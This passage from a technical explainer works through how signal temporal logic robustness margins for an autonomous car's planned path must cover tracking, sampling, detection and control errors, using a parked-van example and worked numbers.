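When the state changes, each predicate's value changes by at most its slope times the size of that change, and the formula's operators never enlarge the result, so $L$ can be the largest slope among the predicates. If the car always stays within a distance $e$ of the plan and $\rho>Le$, the driven path also satisfies the formula.

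The path past the parked van has a robustness of 0.3, and all the predicates in its specification have slope 1. The car will satisfy the specification if, at every moment, it is less than 0.3 metres from its planned position for that moment and its speed is less than 0.3 metres per second from the planned speed. A car that follows the path perfectly at 10 metres per second but half a second late is 5 metres from its planned position, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

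The requirement of bounded slope matters for several common kinds of predicate:

- **Squared distances.** Writing the van requirement as $d^2-4>0$ does not change when it is true, but the slope is $2d$, which increases with distance. If the car may be up to 50 metres from the van, $L$ is 100. The robustness of this requirement is 3.29, so the theorem allows a deviation of only 3 centimetres, although the car could safely deviate by 70.
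- **Time to collision.** This is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed $c$, and its slope has no limit as $c$ approaches zero. Instead of requiring gap$/c>3$, an engineer can require gap$\,-\,3c>0$. The two are equivalent whenever the cars are getting closer, and the second has bounded slope.
- **Sudden changes.** If the speed limit drops from 14 to 8 metres per second at a sign, moving the car by 1 centimetre can change the robustness by 6. No value of $L$ covers such a jump. The formula could require the lower speed from a few metres before the sign, so that a small error in position doesn't matter.

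The engineer also needs a reliable value for $e$. Suppose a controller reduces any sideways error at a rate of 2 per second, while disturbances push the car sideways at up to 0.4 metres per second. For a system this simple, the bound that Das and colleagues derive is

$$e(t)\le\frac{0.4}{2}\left(1-e^{-2t}\right)$$

which never exceeds 0.2 metres and is therefore within the margin of 0.3. Without a controller, the error could reach 1.6 metres after four seconds. Das and colleagues use such bounds to estimate a system's resilience, the largest disturbance under which it is certain to satisfy the formula. Here the car can tolerate sideways disturbances of at least 0.6 metres per second.

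STL-GAN's motion model allows plans that no controller could follow, because speed can drop from 10 metres per second to 1 in a single step. A real car braking at 8 metres per second squared would need 1.1 seconds and end up about 5 metres beyond its planned position, possibly on the crossing. The generator could output accelerations within fixed limits instead of speeds, which would make physical limits on braking and acceleration a hard constraint.

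In the worst case, the errors from sampling, detection and control add up, and the scene limits the margin available to absorb them. The car in the van example has to be between 0.5 and 1.5 metres left of the lane centre as it passes, so no path can have a robustness above 0.5 metres. At 3 metres per second, checking once a second requires a margin of 1.5 metres, more than any path can have. Checking every 0.025 seconds requires only 0.04 metres. Adding detection and control errors of 0.2 metres each brings the total to 0.44 metres. The original path's margin of 0.3 metres is too small, but a path that stays 1 metre left of the lane centre all the way past the van has a margin of 0.5 metres, which leaves 0.06 metres to spare.
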